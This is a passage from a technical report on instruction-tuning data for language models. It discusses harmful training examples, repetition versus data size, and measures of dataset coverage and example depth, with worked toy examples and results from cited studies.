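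But good examples can do more than teach a format. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that fine-tuning on sufficiently good demonstrations may add behaviors the model could not have reached before, rather than only making already accessible behaviors more likely.

The line between style and ability is hard to draw in practice. When Ren and colleagues trained the 14B model on solutions that included the exploratory reasoning, it solved 66.0% of the problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. When they trained it on the same questions and final solutions without that reasoning, it solved 17.0%, close to the base model's 14.7%. This result can fit the superficial alignment hypothesis if thinking at length before answering counts as a style, but it is a counterexample if that counts as an ability.

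### Some examples do harm

Examples can contradict one another. Suppose half the reference answers to some kind of request begin with "Yes" and half with "No", and nothing in the request settles which is right. The best the model can do is give each word a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69 on the first word. More examples of this kind will not lower that loss. Contradictions therefore raise the minimum loss the model can reach, but they don't explain why gains shrink as the loss approaches that minimum.

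Xue and colleagues measured how much of an instruction set a model fails to learn. They turned each training example into a multiple-choice question and tested the fine-tuned model on each question repeatedly. Across ten instruction sets, models consistently failed on an average of 15.3% of their training examples. The researchers identified five causes: contradictions, missing facts, conflicts with what the base model had already learned, forgetting of earlier examples, and too little training.

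To deal with contradictions, one study searched for pairs of similar requests with conflicting answers and had other language models judge them. It deleted wrong answers and, when both were acceptable, kept both but never put them in the same training batch. Accuracy rose by 2.5 to 2.9 points on four models. This worked better than deleting every example the search flagged, which also threw away useful ones. Because the method combines deletion with separation, the gain doesn't show how much each contributed.

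Poor answers can also leave a model worse than it was before fine-tuning. Ren and colleagues trained three base models on the same mathematics questions with two kinds of short solution. One came from a strong model, and the researchers had checked the final results. The other came from NuminaMath, a public collection whose human-written solutions sometimes skip steps. The results for Qwen3-14B were:

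| Test | Base model | Checked solutions | NuminaMath solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 77.8% | 82.4% | 74.8% |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 37.5% | 40.3% | 20.4% |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 64.2% | 71.7% | 52.8% |

The NuminaMath solutions also lowered mathematics and coding scores for the other two models. The two sets of solutions differ in style, author and correctness, so "quality" here covers all three. Still, the questions and their number were the same, and one set raised scores while the other lowered them.

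Many instruction sets now contain answers written by another model, which researchers call the teacher. A stronger teacher often gives better results. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) had three reasoning models answer the same questions, and training on the strongest model's answers worked best.

In the comparisons in *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher* (2026), however, a more accurate teacher did not consistently produce a more accurate student. The paper proposes choosing among several teachers' correct answers by estimating how hard each would be for the student to learn.

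Whether a teacher's answers include reasoning can matter more than the teacher's size. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025), students of a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher that wrote out its reasoning usually did better than students of a 32-billion-parameter teacher that did not. Among the teachers that reasoned, increasing the size helped at first, but then the benefit levelled off.

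Even training on solutions with wrong final answers need not harm a model. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) split a teacher's solutions into those with right and wrong final answers and trained a model on each group. After 16 passes, the model trained on wrong solutions scored 40.0% on AIME 2024, while the one trained on right solutions scored 37.3%. It also scored higher on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science (29.3% against 23.4%), but about a point lower on AIME 2025. The researchers suggest that the wrong solutions came from harder problems, and that attempts at hard problems are useful even when they fail.

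Harmful examples can explain why a very large set may produce a weak model, but gains can shrink without them. O'Neill and colleagues saw shrinking gains on data they had refined to remove contradictory answers.

### The number of examples is not the amount of training

Researchers often measure the effect of data by training on larger and larger sets for a fixed number of passes. Doubling the set then also doubles the number of updates to the model's weights. If they fix the number of updates instead, training makes fewer passes over each example as the set grows, so the number of examples is still not the only thing that changes.

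Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, separate the two in a formula. In this report's notation, X is the size of the model, N the number of different examples, and T the total number of examples seen, counting repeats:

L = E + (L₀ − E) · h / (1 + h), where h = A/X^α + B/T^β + C · X^γ/N^δ

L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. The three terms in h represent the effects of too small a model, too little training, and overfitting to too few examples. When training makes a single pass through the data, T equals N, so the last two terms shrink together and fitting a curve to such runs can't separate their effects. Bryant and Liu tested the formula on image recognition, a physics simulation and language model pretraining, but not on instruction tuning.

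Kopiczko and colleagues tested this with nested sets of 200 to 51,200 examples containing long written-out reasoning, often thousands of tokens before the final answer. Each update used one example, so they could hold the total at 51,200 updates while varying how often the model saw each example. They trained each model from the start with its own learning-rate schedule. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA.

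| Passes | Different examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6 | 25.4 | 21.8 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

Olmo3-7B averaged 39% accuracy after 32 passes over 1,600 examples and 17% after one pass over 51,200. If anything, the comparison favoured the single pass, because the researchers had chosen each model's learning rate to suit single-pass training. Accuracy stopped improving at about the point where a model could predict nearly every token of its training answers. With further passes, both Qwen models got worse, while Olmo3-7B held steady. Loss on held-out answers rose with repetition even while accuracy improved.

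Much of the difference comes from whether the models finished their answers. The researchers capped answers at 30,000 tokens, and an answer without a final result counted as wrong. Olmo3-7B finished only 24% of its answers after one pass, compared with 89% after 32 passes.

On GPQA, the model trained for one pass finished 244 of 792 answers and got 43.0% of those right. After 16 passes it finished 781 and got 40.6% of those right, so repetition brought no gain in accuracy among finished answers. The single-pass model may have finished mainly on easier questions, so the other model's reasoning could still be better. The experiment does show that repetition taught the model to finish long reasoning, but it doesn't show that 1,600 examples teach more about mathematics and science than 51,200.

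Ren and colleagues found the same advantage in a separate test. They trained Qwen3-14B for 640 updates in each of three setups, which differed in the number of examples per update.

| Different examples | Passes | Examples per update | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1 | 32 | 48.0% | 46.8% |
| 2,500 | 8 | 32 | 61.7% | 59.9% |
| 20,000 | 8 | 256 | 66.0% | 63.3% |

Eight passes over the small set beat one pass over the large one, and eight passes over the large set were best. More examples therefore still helped once the model had seen each one often enough, though the last run also used eight times as much computing. Ren and colleagues also saw that answers became much longer early in training, then shortened as accuracy recovered. A single pass may end before the answers shorten.

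Whether more examples helped also depended on which model wrote them. Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B on solutions by two teachers, Qwen3-8B and the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B, and quadrupled the number of updates from 6,400 to 25,600. With the stronger teacher, the best average accuracy rose from 26.1% to 35.5%, and the share of problems the model solved at least once in several tries rose from 55.0% to 66.6%.

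With the weak teacher, that share fell from 54.0% to 49.5%. Average accuracy fell only from 21.6% to 20.8%, which could easily be noise, since each AIME test has 30 problems. More data from the weak teacher clearly stopped helping, but it is less certain that it did harm.

The strong teacher's results also show how much the gain from extra examples depends on the number of passes. With one pass, quadrupling the examples from 6,400 to 25,600 raised average accuracy by 2.7 points. With 16 passes, quadrupling them from 400 to 1,600 raised it by 9.4 points. Part of the difference may come from the smaller starting size, but an experiment with only single passes would have produced a much flatter curve of accuracy against data size.

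O'Neill and colleagues give nearly the opposite advice, which is to add fresh examples and stop training after about two passes. More data did not make longer training worthwhile. In all twelve comparisons with 10,000 or 15,000 examples, validation loss was higher after four passes than after the better of one and two passes.

The two studies disagree less than their advice suggests. Both found that validation loss rises with heavy repetition while performance on the target task holds steady or improves. They differ mainly in their goals and in what they counted as a drawback.

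- **The task:** Kopiczko and colleagues taught models to produce very long reasoning, where failing to finish was the main problem. O'Neill and colleagues trained models for particular business jobs.
- **The side effects:** O'Neill and colleagues checked whether models still followed general instructions. On the larger sets, IFEval accuracy fell between one and four passes in ten of twelve cases, by an average of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Kopiczko and colleagues used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and compared the probabilities that the model gave to each option. They found less forgetting with repetition than with more data, but this test doesn't require the model to write an answer or obey an instruction.
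- **The starting point:** The untuned 8-billion-parameter models in the business experiments already scored 0.78 on IFEval, so they had a lot to lose. Qwen3-14B, in the experiment by Ren and colleagues, began at 0.64 and improved to 0.69 after eight passes over the large set.

The learning rate may also account for some of the damage. O'Neill and colleagues usually lowered it towards the end of training. In one additional run of eight passes, they did not lower it, and IFEval accuracy was 0.15 instead of 0.39, although validation loss was almost the same. A fair measurement of what extra examples add would therefore require tuning the number of passes and the learning rate separately for each set size.

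## How can the coverage of an instruction set be measured?

Researchers measure the coverage of an instruction set indirectly, using proxies such as the words in the set, the skills its examples require, or the distances between embeddings. They can't measure it directly because nobody has a list of every task that people might give a language model.

*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) divides diversity into three parts. Variety is the number of kinds of example in a set, balance is how evenly the examples are spread across those kinds, and disparity is how much the kinds differ. Coverage is mainly about variety, but most measures combine all three.

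Three tiny sets can help to compare the measures:

- **Mixed set:** four unrelated requests, which are to translate a sentence, solve an equation, write a poem and explain a tax rule.
- **Paired set:** the translation twice and the equation twice.
- **Lopsided set:** the translation three times and the equation once.

The mixed set has the most variety. The paired and lopsided sets contain the same two requests, but the paired set has better balance.

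### Words

The oldest measures look at vocabulary. The type-token ratio is the number of distinct words in a text divided by the total number of words. "The dog saw the cat" has four distinct words out of five, for a ratio of 0.8. Longer texts reuse more words, so the ratio falls with length. A refinement, vocd-D, calculates the ratio for samples of several lengths k and finds the number D that best fits this curve:

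ratio = (D/k) · (√(1 + 2k/D) − 1)

A higher D means a more varied vocabulary.

These ratios can miss repetition entirely. In *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025) calculated the type-token ratio of 30 random tokens from each example, then averaged the ratios over the set. Sets made up of 10,000 copies of a single example scored higher (0.887) than sets of 10,000 examples drawn at random from a large pool (0.870). The average reflects how varied the wording is within a typical example, so repeating an example doesn't lower it.

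Other vocabulary measures compare examples with each other. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Macro to Micro*, list several:

- the share of distinct n-grams (runs of n words) in the whole set
- self-BLEU, which measures how much each text's wording overlaps with that of the others
- the entropy of the tokens, which is high when the set uses many tokens about equally often
- the compression ratio, or the original file size divided by the compressed size.

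Repetitive text compresses well, so a high compression ratio normally means low diversity, although the paper marks it the other way round.

All four can detect copied text, but they don't capture meaning. "What is 15% of 80?" and "Find fifteen hundredths of eighty" are the same problem but share almost no words. "Sort this list in Python" and "Sort this list in Haskell" differ by one word but require knowledge of different programming languages.

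### Tags

Tags describe what a request requires, regardless of its wording. In *#InsTag*, Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT tag the requests in a collection of public instruction sets, without giving it a fixed list of tags. Many of the tags were variants of each other, such as "information request" and "request for information", so the researchers cleaned them up in stages.

| Stage | Tags left |
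|---|---|
| ChatGPT's original tags | over 100,000 |
| Drop tags with fewer than 20 uses | 8,541 |
| Merge variants in spelling and word form | 7,157 |
| Merge tags with similar embeddings | 6,587 |

They also merged tags that almost always appeared together, such as "mathematics" and "math problem". They then defined an instruction set's diversity as the share of all the remaining tags that appear in it:

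tag coverage = distinct tags in the set / distinct tags in the whole collection

The tags seem fairly accurate. GPT-4 checked the tags on 2,000 requests and found no mistakes in 96.1% of cases. It separately checked whether tags kept the same meaning across requests and approved 86.6% of cases. Three people reviewed 40 of the 4,000 cases and accepted all 40 by majority vote.

Du and colleagues used a similar procedure, in a different order, to get the 21,378 tags they kept for Infinity Instruct. They had the model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write the tags, then merged those whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.91, keeping the most common wording. A clustering step merged more near-synonyms. They dropped tags with fewer than 100 uses only after these merges.

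Dropping infrequent tags before merging tags that name the same skill can lose a rare skill. Suppose ChatGPT gives one skill ten different names and uses each name 15 times. Lu and colleagues' procedure drops all ten before merging them. Merging first would produce a single tag with 150 uses, enough to pass even the higher cutoff.

So the two totals don't show that one collection contains three times as many skills as the other. Du and colleagues chose their thresholds by looking at the results, and different thresholds would have produced a different total. Both procedures also remove rare tags. Some of these are noise, but others are real skills, and tag coverage can't detect that an instruction set is missing examples of a skill whose tag was removed.

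Tag coverage also ignores balance. One example is enough to cover a tag, so the paired and lopsided sets both cover two tags. It ignores disparity too, since adding geometry to a set of algebra problems raises the score as much as adding poetry.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MIG*, tried to account for both. Their method links tags with similar names in a network. Each example has a quality score, which it adds as credit to each of its tags, and some of the credit passes along the links to related tags. The total for the set is:

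E = Σ φ(credit of each tag)

The function φ rises more and more slowly, so the first examples of a tag add more to the score than later ones. Suppose φ is the square root, every example has one tag and a quality of 1, and there are no links. Then the mixed set scores 4, the paired set 2√2 ≈ 2.83 and the lopsided set √3 + 1 ≈ 2.73.

The MIG score rewards balance, as entropy does, but it can rise when entropy falls. Adding another translation to the paired set makes the split between tags uneven, which lowers their entropy but raises the MIG score from 2.83 to 3.15. The score also rises with the quality of the examples, so it doesn't measure coverage alone.

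Every method that measures coverage with tags depends on the tagger's judgement. Chen and colleagues illustrate their method with a request for a story in which the Pokémon Pikachu has trouble breathing. The request is tagged "story write" and "medical advice", so a children's story would count towards coverage of medicine.

### Distances between embeddings

Embeddings allow researchers to compare requests without naming any skills. The distance d between two examples is usually 1 minus the cosine of their embeddings. The most common measure averages it over all pairs:

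mean pairwise distance = 2/(n(n − 1)) · Σ d(i, j), over all pairs i < j

If unrelated requests in the toy sets have a cosine of 0, they are at distance 1, while copies are at distance 0. The mixed set then scores 1. In the paired set, four of the six pairs contain different requests, so it scores 0.67. In the lopsided set, only three do, so it scores 0.5.

A second measure looks only at each example's closest neighbour:

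nearest-neighbour distance = (1/n) · Σ (distance from i to the closest other example)

The mixed set again scores 1. The paired set scores 0 because every example has an exact copy. The lopsided set scores 0.25 because its one equation is still at distance 1 from everything else. The two measures therefore rank the diversity of the paired and lopsided sets in opposite orders.

The same kind of disagreement appears at a realistic scale in Yang and colleagues' experiments, where each set has 10,000 examples and each score is an average over three sets of the same kind.

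| How they built the set | Mean pairwise distance | Nearest-neighbour distance |
|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 0.634 | 0.606 |
| 5,000 examples, each twice | 0.634 | 0.001 |
| 100 examples, each 100 times | 0.634 | 0.001 |
| Examples farthest from the rest of the pool | 0.789 | 0.407 |

Mean pairwise distance misses copied examples because very few pairs are copies of each other. Even in a set with only 100 distinct examples, about 99% of pairs consist of different ones. Nearest-neighbour distance detects the copying but doesn't distinguish a set made by copying 5,000 distinct examples from one made by copying 100.

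The last row shows a weakness of maximising total distance. The researchers chose the examples with the largest total distance to all the others. This raised the mean pairwise distance, but each example's nearest neighbour was closer than in a random set. Many of the chosen examples were probably outliers of the same kind, far from most of the pool but close to each other.

A third approach measures the volume that the embeddings span. It takes the logarithm of the determinant of the n-by-n matrix of cosines between all n examples. For two examples with cosine s, the determinant is 1 − s², which is 1 for unrelated examples, 0.19 for a cosine of 0.9, and 0 for copies. The mixed set scores log 1 = 0. The paired and lopsided sets both score minus infinity, since a single exact copy reduces the volume to zero.

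The volume is also zero whenever a set has more examples than an embedding has entries, because the embeddings can't all point in independent directions. Su and colleagues avoid this by adding a small constant to the matrix's diagonal.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity Measurement and Subset Selection for Instruction Tuning Datasets*, instead use a similarity that falls off exponentially with squared distance, which doesn't have this limit. They then compare the set with an artificial reference set of the same size, made of random points on a sphere:

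log-determinant distance = (1/N) · log(det R / det L)

One measure of an instruction set's diversity compares its similarity matrix, L, with that of a reference set, R. A lower value means more diversity. The similarity between examples is based on the weight changes each would cause in the model, not on the meaning of the text. G-Vendi, a more recent measure, combines this idea with the Vendi score.

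### The Vendi score

*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) adapts the effective number of species, a measure ecologists often use to describe a habitat. It is the exponential of the entropy of the species' shares. A forest with two equally common species scores 2. If one species makes up 99% of the trees, the score is close to 1.

Instruction sets don't come with a list of species, so the Vendi score starts from similarities. It divides the matrix K of similarities by n and finds the eigenvalues λ of the result. These are never negative and they add up to 1, so they can take the place of the species' shares:

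Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ · ln λ)

Each eigenvalue measures how much of the set lies along one independent direction in the embedding space. For the toy sets, the calculation goes as follows:

- **Mixed set:** K has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. All four eigenvalues of K/4 are 1/4, the entropy is ln 4, and the score is 4.
- **Paired set:** Each pair of copies forms a two-by-two block of ones, which contributes one eigenvalue of 2/4 and one of 0. The entropy is ln 2 and the score is 2.
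- **Lopsided set:** The three copies form a block that contributes an eigenvalue of 3/4, and the equation contributes 1/4. The entropy is 0.75 · 0.288 + 0.25 · 1.386 = 0.562, and the score is e^0.562 = 1.75.

| Measure | Mixed set | Paired set | Lopsided set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct tags | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Log-determinant | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |
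| Vendi score | 4 | 2 | 1.75 |

All five measures rank the mixed set as the most diverse, but they differ on whether the paired set is more diverse than the lopsided set, less diverse, or equally diverse.

The Vendi score also handles heavy duplication better. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, 5,000 examples repeated twice scored about 62% as high as a random set, and 100 examples repeated 100 times scored about 3% as high.

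Very different sets can still have the same score. Two requests with a cosine similarity of 0.5 have eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25, so they score 1.75, the same as the lopsided set.

There is also more than one Vendi score. Pasarkar and Dieng (2023), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, extended it to a whole family, with a setting q that controls how much rare kinds count:

Vendi score of order q = (Σ λ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

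The original score is the limit as q approaches 1. For the lopsided set, the score is 1.87 at q = 0.5, 1.75 at q = 1 and 1.6 at q = 2. Yang and colleagues used q = 0.5, so their values aren't comparable with those from the original formula.

With cosine similarity, the score can't exceed the number of entries in an embedding, because K has no more non-zero eigenvalues than that. If each embedding has 384 entries, a set of a million examples can score at most 384.

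### How well a set represents a pool

Distances and the Vendi score need only the instruction set itself. Other measures ask how well the set represents a larger pool. Facility location, which takes its name from the problem of placing warehouses near customers, finds the most similar example in the set for every example in the pool. Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Data Diversity Matters for Robust Instruction Tuning*, define it as:

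facility location = Σ over the pool (similarity to the closest example in the set)

In this version, higher values are better. Yang and colleagues print the formula with distances, which would make lower values better, but they treat higher values as more diverse in their reported results.

If the pool consists of the four requests in the mixed set, that set scores 4 and the other two sets score 2 each. Adding copies of a request to a set doesn't change its score. If the pool instead contains nine translations, all with the same embedding, and one equation, a single translation scores 9 out of 10, and adding the poem and the tax question would not raise the score.

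Bukharin and colleagues checked whether the measure matches an ordinary idea of variety. They chose 3,000 examples from the Alpaca set to maximise facility location and extracted the main verb and its object from each instruction. The chosen examples had more distinct verb–noun pairs than a random selection, and the pairs were more evenly distributed.

Cluster entropy first sorts the pool into groups with similar embeddings. If p is the share of the instruction set that falls into a given cluster, the measure is:

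cluster entropy = −Σ p · log p

The entropy is highest when the set has the same number of examples from every cluster. If each distinct request in the toy sets has its own cluster, the exponential of the entropy is 4, 2 and 1.75, the same as the Vendi score. Unlike the Vendi score, the entropy ignores differences within a cluster and treats all clusters as equally different.

Yang and colleagues divided their pool into 1,000 clusters, so the maximum entropy was 9.97 bits. Random sets scored 9.80. Sets of 5,000 examples repeated twice scored 9.72, only slightly lower, even though half the examples were copies. The sets of faraway examples had a much higher mean pairwise distance than random ones but scored only 6.52, the same as if their examples were spread evenly over about 92 clusters.

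Maximum cluster entropy may not be desirable, because it requires an equal number of examples from each cluster regardless of how common each task is.

Yang and colleagues' own measure, NovelSum, gives more weight to nearby examples and accounts for how crowded each part of the pool is.

### Counting cells on a map

The most literal way to measure coverage doesn't work in an embedding space with hundreds of dimensions. It divides the space into cells and counts how many contain an example. Cutting each of 384 dimensions in half produces 2^384 cells, a number with 116 digits. Nearly every distinct example would probably have a cell to itself, so the count would be close to the number of examples for almost any set.

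In *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth* (2025), Wu, Du and colleagues therefore use t-SNE to flatten the embeddings onto a two-dimensional map, then lay a grid over it. Du and colleagues also use t-SNE, which Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton published in 2008.

t-SNE tries to keep neighbours together. For each example, it converts the distances to all the others into probabilities of being a neighbour. It sets the scale of distance separately for each example, so that every example has about the same effective number of neighbours. It then moves the points around the map until the neighbour probabilities there match the original ones as closely as possible.

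t-SNE distorts area because it uses a shorter distance scale where examples are crowded than where they are sparse. A thousand near-identical arithmetic problems can therefore take up about as much of the map as a thousand very different essays. A subject's area on the map depends more on how many examples of it the pool contains than on how varied they are.

Long distances on a t-SNE map are also unreliable. When two examples are far apart, their neighbour probability is close to zero, so t-SNE does little to fix the exact distance between them on the map. The gap between two clusters may therefore have little to do with how different they are. A different random start can also change the layout.

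The grid also limits how high a coverage score can be. Wu and colleagues use a grid of 250,000 cells (500 by 500) and instruction sets of 20,000 examples. Even if every example had its own cell, only 8% of the cells would be occupied. A set of that size therefore can't score above 8%, and a score of 8% wouldn't mean that it misses 92% of all tasks.

The two teams also define an occupied cell differently. Du and colleagues count cells with at least one instruction, while Wu and colleagues write that they count cells with more than one, which limits the count to 10,000 cells, or 4%.

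This difference could change which of two sets scores higher. A set with one example in each of 20,000 cells gets the highest score possible for its size under the first definition and zero under the second. If 20,000 examples fell on the grid at random, about 19,200 cells would contain at least one example, but only about 760 would contain more than one. The second definition gives higher scores to sets whose examples fall in small groups. Wu and colleagues may have meant "at least one", since the two teams share several members.

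Du and colleagues also calculate the entropy of the examples' distribution over a coarser grid of 200 by 200 cells. In samples of 20,000 instructions, their own set scored 5.02 and Magpie scored 4.98. If they used natural logarithms, these are the scores of examples spread evenly over about 152 and 145 cells, a lead of around 5%.

### Why no measure is neutral

Every measure of coverage depends on choices the researcher makes before calculating it. If the measure uses embeddings, the choice of embedding model can change both the scores and how instruction sets rank. Yang and colleagues found that random sets from the same pool had a mean pairwise distance of 0.634 with embeddings from Llama-3-8B and 0.230 with those from Qwen-2.5-7B. Four requests that are all 0.634 apart have a Vendi score of 3.4, compared with 1.9 if they are all 0.230 apart.

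The order of the datasets also changed with the embedding model. A sample of Alpaca had a higher mean pairwise distance than a sample of WizardLM with Llama's embeddings (0.605 against 0.578), but a lower one with Qwen's (0.189 against 0.211).

Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding measures on sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. They built sequences of five sets in which only one property increased: variety, balance or disparity. They then checked whether each measure put the sets in the right order. No measure was reliable on all three properties. Graph entropy, which measures how evenly each example's distances to the others are distributed, did best overall. Its average rank correlation with the true order was 0.88, compared with 0.82 for nearest-neighbour distance and 0.77 for the Vendi score.

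Mean pairwise distance did much worse, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. Its results also depended on the embedding model. With the small model MiniLM, it captured both variety and balance poorly. With the larger E5, it captured balance well but variety still poorly. A model trained to represent writing style could not detect differences in topic at all. These tests used single sentences, so the ranking of measures may differ for requests with long answers.

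Researchers must also decide which part of an example to measure. Bukharin and colleagues embed only the instruction, although the model learns to predict only the answer. Li, Li and colleagues therefore measure instructions and answers separately. Yang and colleagues embed at most 256 tokens of each example, so anything after that has no effect on the score.

The size of the cells or clusters matters just as much. On a ten-by-ten grid, almost any large instruction set would fill every cell, while on a very fine grid, nearly every distinct example would have its own cell. Another measure, cluster inertia, adds up the squared distances from each example to the centre of its cluster. When Yang and colleagues calculated it with 200 clusters, their sets with 100 distinct examples scored zero, the same as sets with only one, because every distinct example could have its own cluster.

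In measures that use a pool of examples, the pool stands for the whole range of possible tasks. Yang and colleagues removed examples shorter than 256 tokens and most non-English text from their pool. A set could represent this pool perfectly and still contain no brief factual questions and no French, and adding either might not raise its score.

Most scores change with the number of examples, and not all in the same direction. Lu and colleagues observed that larger sets usually cover more tags. Sums of distances also grow as examples are added, but nearest-neighbour distance tends to fall because the examples sit closer together. Wang, Shen and colleagues found that Dolly, with 15,000 examples, had a much higher log-determinant than sets of about 50,000, even though it was less diverse when they compared equal numbers of examples.

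Comparing samples of equal size avoids this problem, but the score then measures how varied a typical sample is rather than the full dataset. Du and colleagues drew 20,000 instructions from each dataset to compare how widely they spread across the map. Their own dataset has 1.46 million instructions, so the sample leaves out most of its rare tasks.

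## How can the depth of an example be measured?

The depth of an example is how much it can teach a model. An instruction set can cover a thousand subjects and still teach a model very little if every example is trivial for it. Some researchers estimate depth from the example's content, such as the number of skills it requires, while others use a model's loss on the answer.

These measures often disagree, as three invented examples illustrate:

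- **Poem:** a request for a short poem about autumn, with an answer of 100 tokens.
- **Hard equation:** a cubic equation to solve, with a proof that there are no other solutions, in 200 tokens.
- **Padded equation:** the equation 2x + 3 = 11, with an answer that takes 500 tokens to explain every small step.

### Judging the content

The simplest content measure is the number of tags, which stands in for the number of skills an example needs. Du and colleagues count an instruction as complex if it has more than four tags.

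Whether an example has more than four tags depends on how finely the tagger divides skills. Du and colleagues kept every instruction with more than four tags, and their whole selection was about 1.2 million of 7 million, so at most about a sixth of their pool had that many. Wu and colleagues divided a different pool into seven equal groups by number of tags, and the lowest group had one to four, so about six sevenths of their examples would count as complex under the same rule.

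Another option is to have a language model rate how complex a request is. This approach often builds on Evol-Instruct, in which a language model rewrites a request to make it harder, for example by adding reasoning steps or making it more specific. Deita, a method for selecting training data, uses Evol-Instruct to produce a series of harder versions of a request. ChatGPT scores the versions side by side, and a smaller model learns to reproduce the scores. The scores therefore depend on which features ChatGPT rates as complex. A request for a product description in exactly 50 words, without the letter "e", may score highly even though it teaches little that is useful for other tasks.

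Answer length is the easiest measure to compute, but it would rank the padded equation as the deepest of the three examples. It can also appear to work better than it does, because LLM judges give long answers higher scores.

Content measures give an example the same score no matter which model will train on it, so the cubic would count as deep even for a model that already solves such problems perfectly.

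### Using the model's own loss

Loss-based measures depend on the model. The simplest is the base model's perplexity (e raised to the loss) on the answer. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) compares the loss on the answer with and without the request:

IFD = loss(answer | request) / loss(answer alone)

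The IFD is low when the request makes the answer much easier to predict. An IFD close to 1 means that the request hardly helps, which researchers take as a sign of difficulty. An IFD above 1 means that the request makes the answer harder to predict, so the request and answer may not match.

For a third measure, researchers fine-tune the base model briefly on a small sample of the pool, then calculate how far the loss on each remaining example has fallen. The table gives invented values for the three examples, with all losses per token.

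| | Poem | Hard equation | Padded equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's loss | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Perplexity | 7.4 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Loss without the request | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| IFD | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Loss after trial fine-tuning | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Drop in loss | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The poem ranks deepest on all three measures, mainly because there are many good ways to write a poem about autumn. Even a model that writes excellent poems can't predict which one the training set contains.

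### Combining loss and tags

Wu and colleagues start from the drop in loss but try to correct for this problem and for wordy answers. They estimate depth in four steps.

1. **Measure the total drop in loss over the answer.** The poem scores 100 × 0.3 = 30, the hard equation 40 and the padded equation 50. The padded equation wins only because its answer is long.
2. **Divide by the number of tokens in the answer.** The scores become 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. This removes the advantage of length, but it also ignores how much the task demands.
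3. **Multiply by the number of tags.** Wu and colleagues argue that a question requires about the same skills and knowledge whether the answer is brief or wordy. If the poem has two tags, the hard equation five and the padded equation two, the scores are 0.6, 1.0 and 0.2.
4. **Rank each example among its neighbours.** The neighbours are the examples in the same region of the embedding map. Loss is generally higher on creative writing than on mathematics or code, so selecting by the score from step 3 would favour creative writing. Suppose the poem scores higher than 20% of the examples around it, the hard equation higher than 95% and the padded equation higher than 40%. Their final depths are 0.20, 0.95 and 0.40.

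The hard equation now ranks deepest and the poem shallowest. Wu and colleagues report that this final rank predicts validation loss significantly better than the raw drop, but they give no figures. The comparison also tests all the corrections together, so it doesn't show which of them matter.

In theory, an example's depth is the drop in loss after the model trains on that example, but Wu and colleagues estimated it by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on a small random sample and measuring the drop on examples outside that sample. A large drop therefore means that training on other examples improved the model's prediction of this example's answer. An example that teaches something found nowhere else in the pool might show almost no drop.

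The theory also assumes that similar examples are redundant, so it sets the depth of each region of the map by its deepest example alone. This is a strong assumption, given that new examples of a single narrow task kept lowering the validation loss in experiments by O'Neill and colleagues.

Because of measurement error, taking the maximum can also make crowded regions seem deeper than sparse ones. If all the examples in a region were equally deep and their scores differed only by normally distributed error, the highest of 10 scores would be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of 100 about 2.5.

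### Opposite readings of the same drop

The Infinity Instruct report, by Du and colleagues, treats a *small* drop in loss as the sign of a hard example. It does so even though it shares four authors with the paper by Wu and colleagues and comes from the same institute, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Du and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 instructions from each subject category. They then selected the 50,000 instructions whose loss per token had fallen least, which they call "hard-to-follow".

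They used two other rules to find difficult examples. One selected examples with more than four tags, and the other selected 200,000 instructions on which the base model's loss was more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average.

These rules pick different examples from the invented set:

| Rule | Deepest or hardest example |
|---|---|
| Largest drop per token | Poem |
| Smallest drop per token | Padded equation |
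| Highest base loss | Poem |
| Most tags | Hard equation |
| Wu and colleagues' final rank | Hard equation |

Even "smallest drop" is ambiguous, because Du and colleagues describe their measure as the reduction in loss in one place and the reduction ratio in another. The padded equation has the smallest absolute drop, at 0.1. But the poem has the smallest drop as a share of the starting loss, at 15%, compared with 17% for the padded equation and 25% for the hard equation.

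If the loss on an example falls a lot, the model can learn this kind of example. If it hardly falls, the model either knew the answer already or still hasn't learned it, and more training is worthwhile only in the second case. The size of the drop doesn't show which case applies, so it makes sense to check whether the remaining loss is high.

The two teams also wanted the examples for different purposes. Wu and colleagues were choosing examples to train on, while Du and colleagues were choosing seeds that a strong language model would develop into new and harder requests. The model would also write new answers, so a wrong answer does less damage in a seed than in a training set.

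### What a high loss can mean

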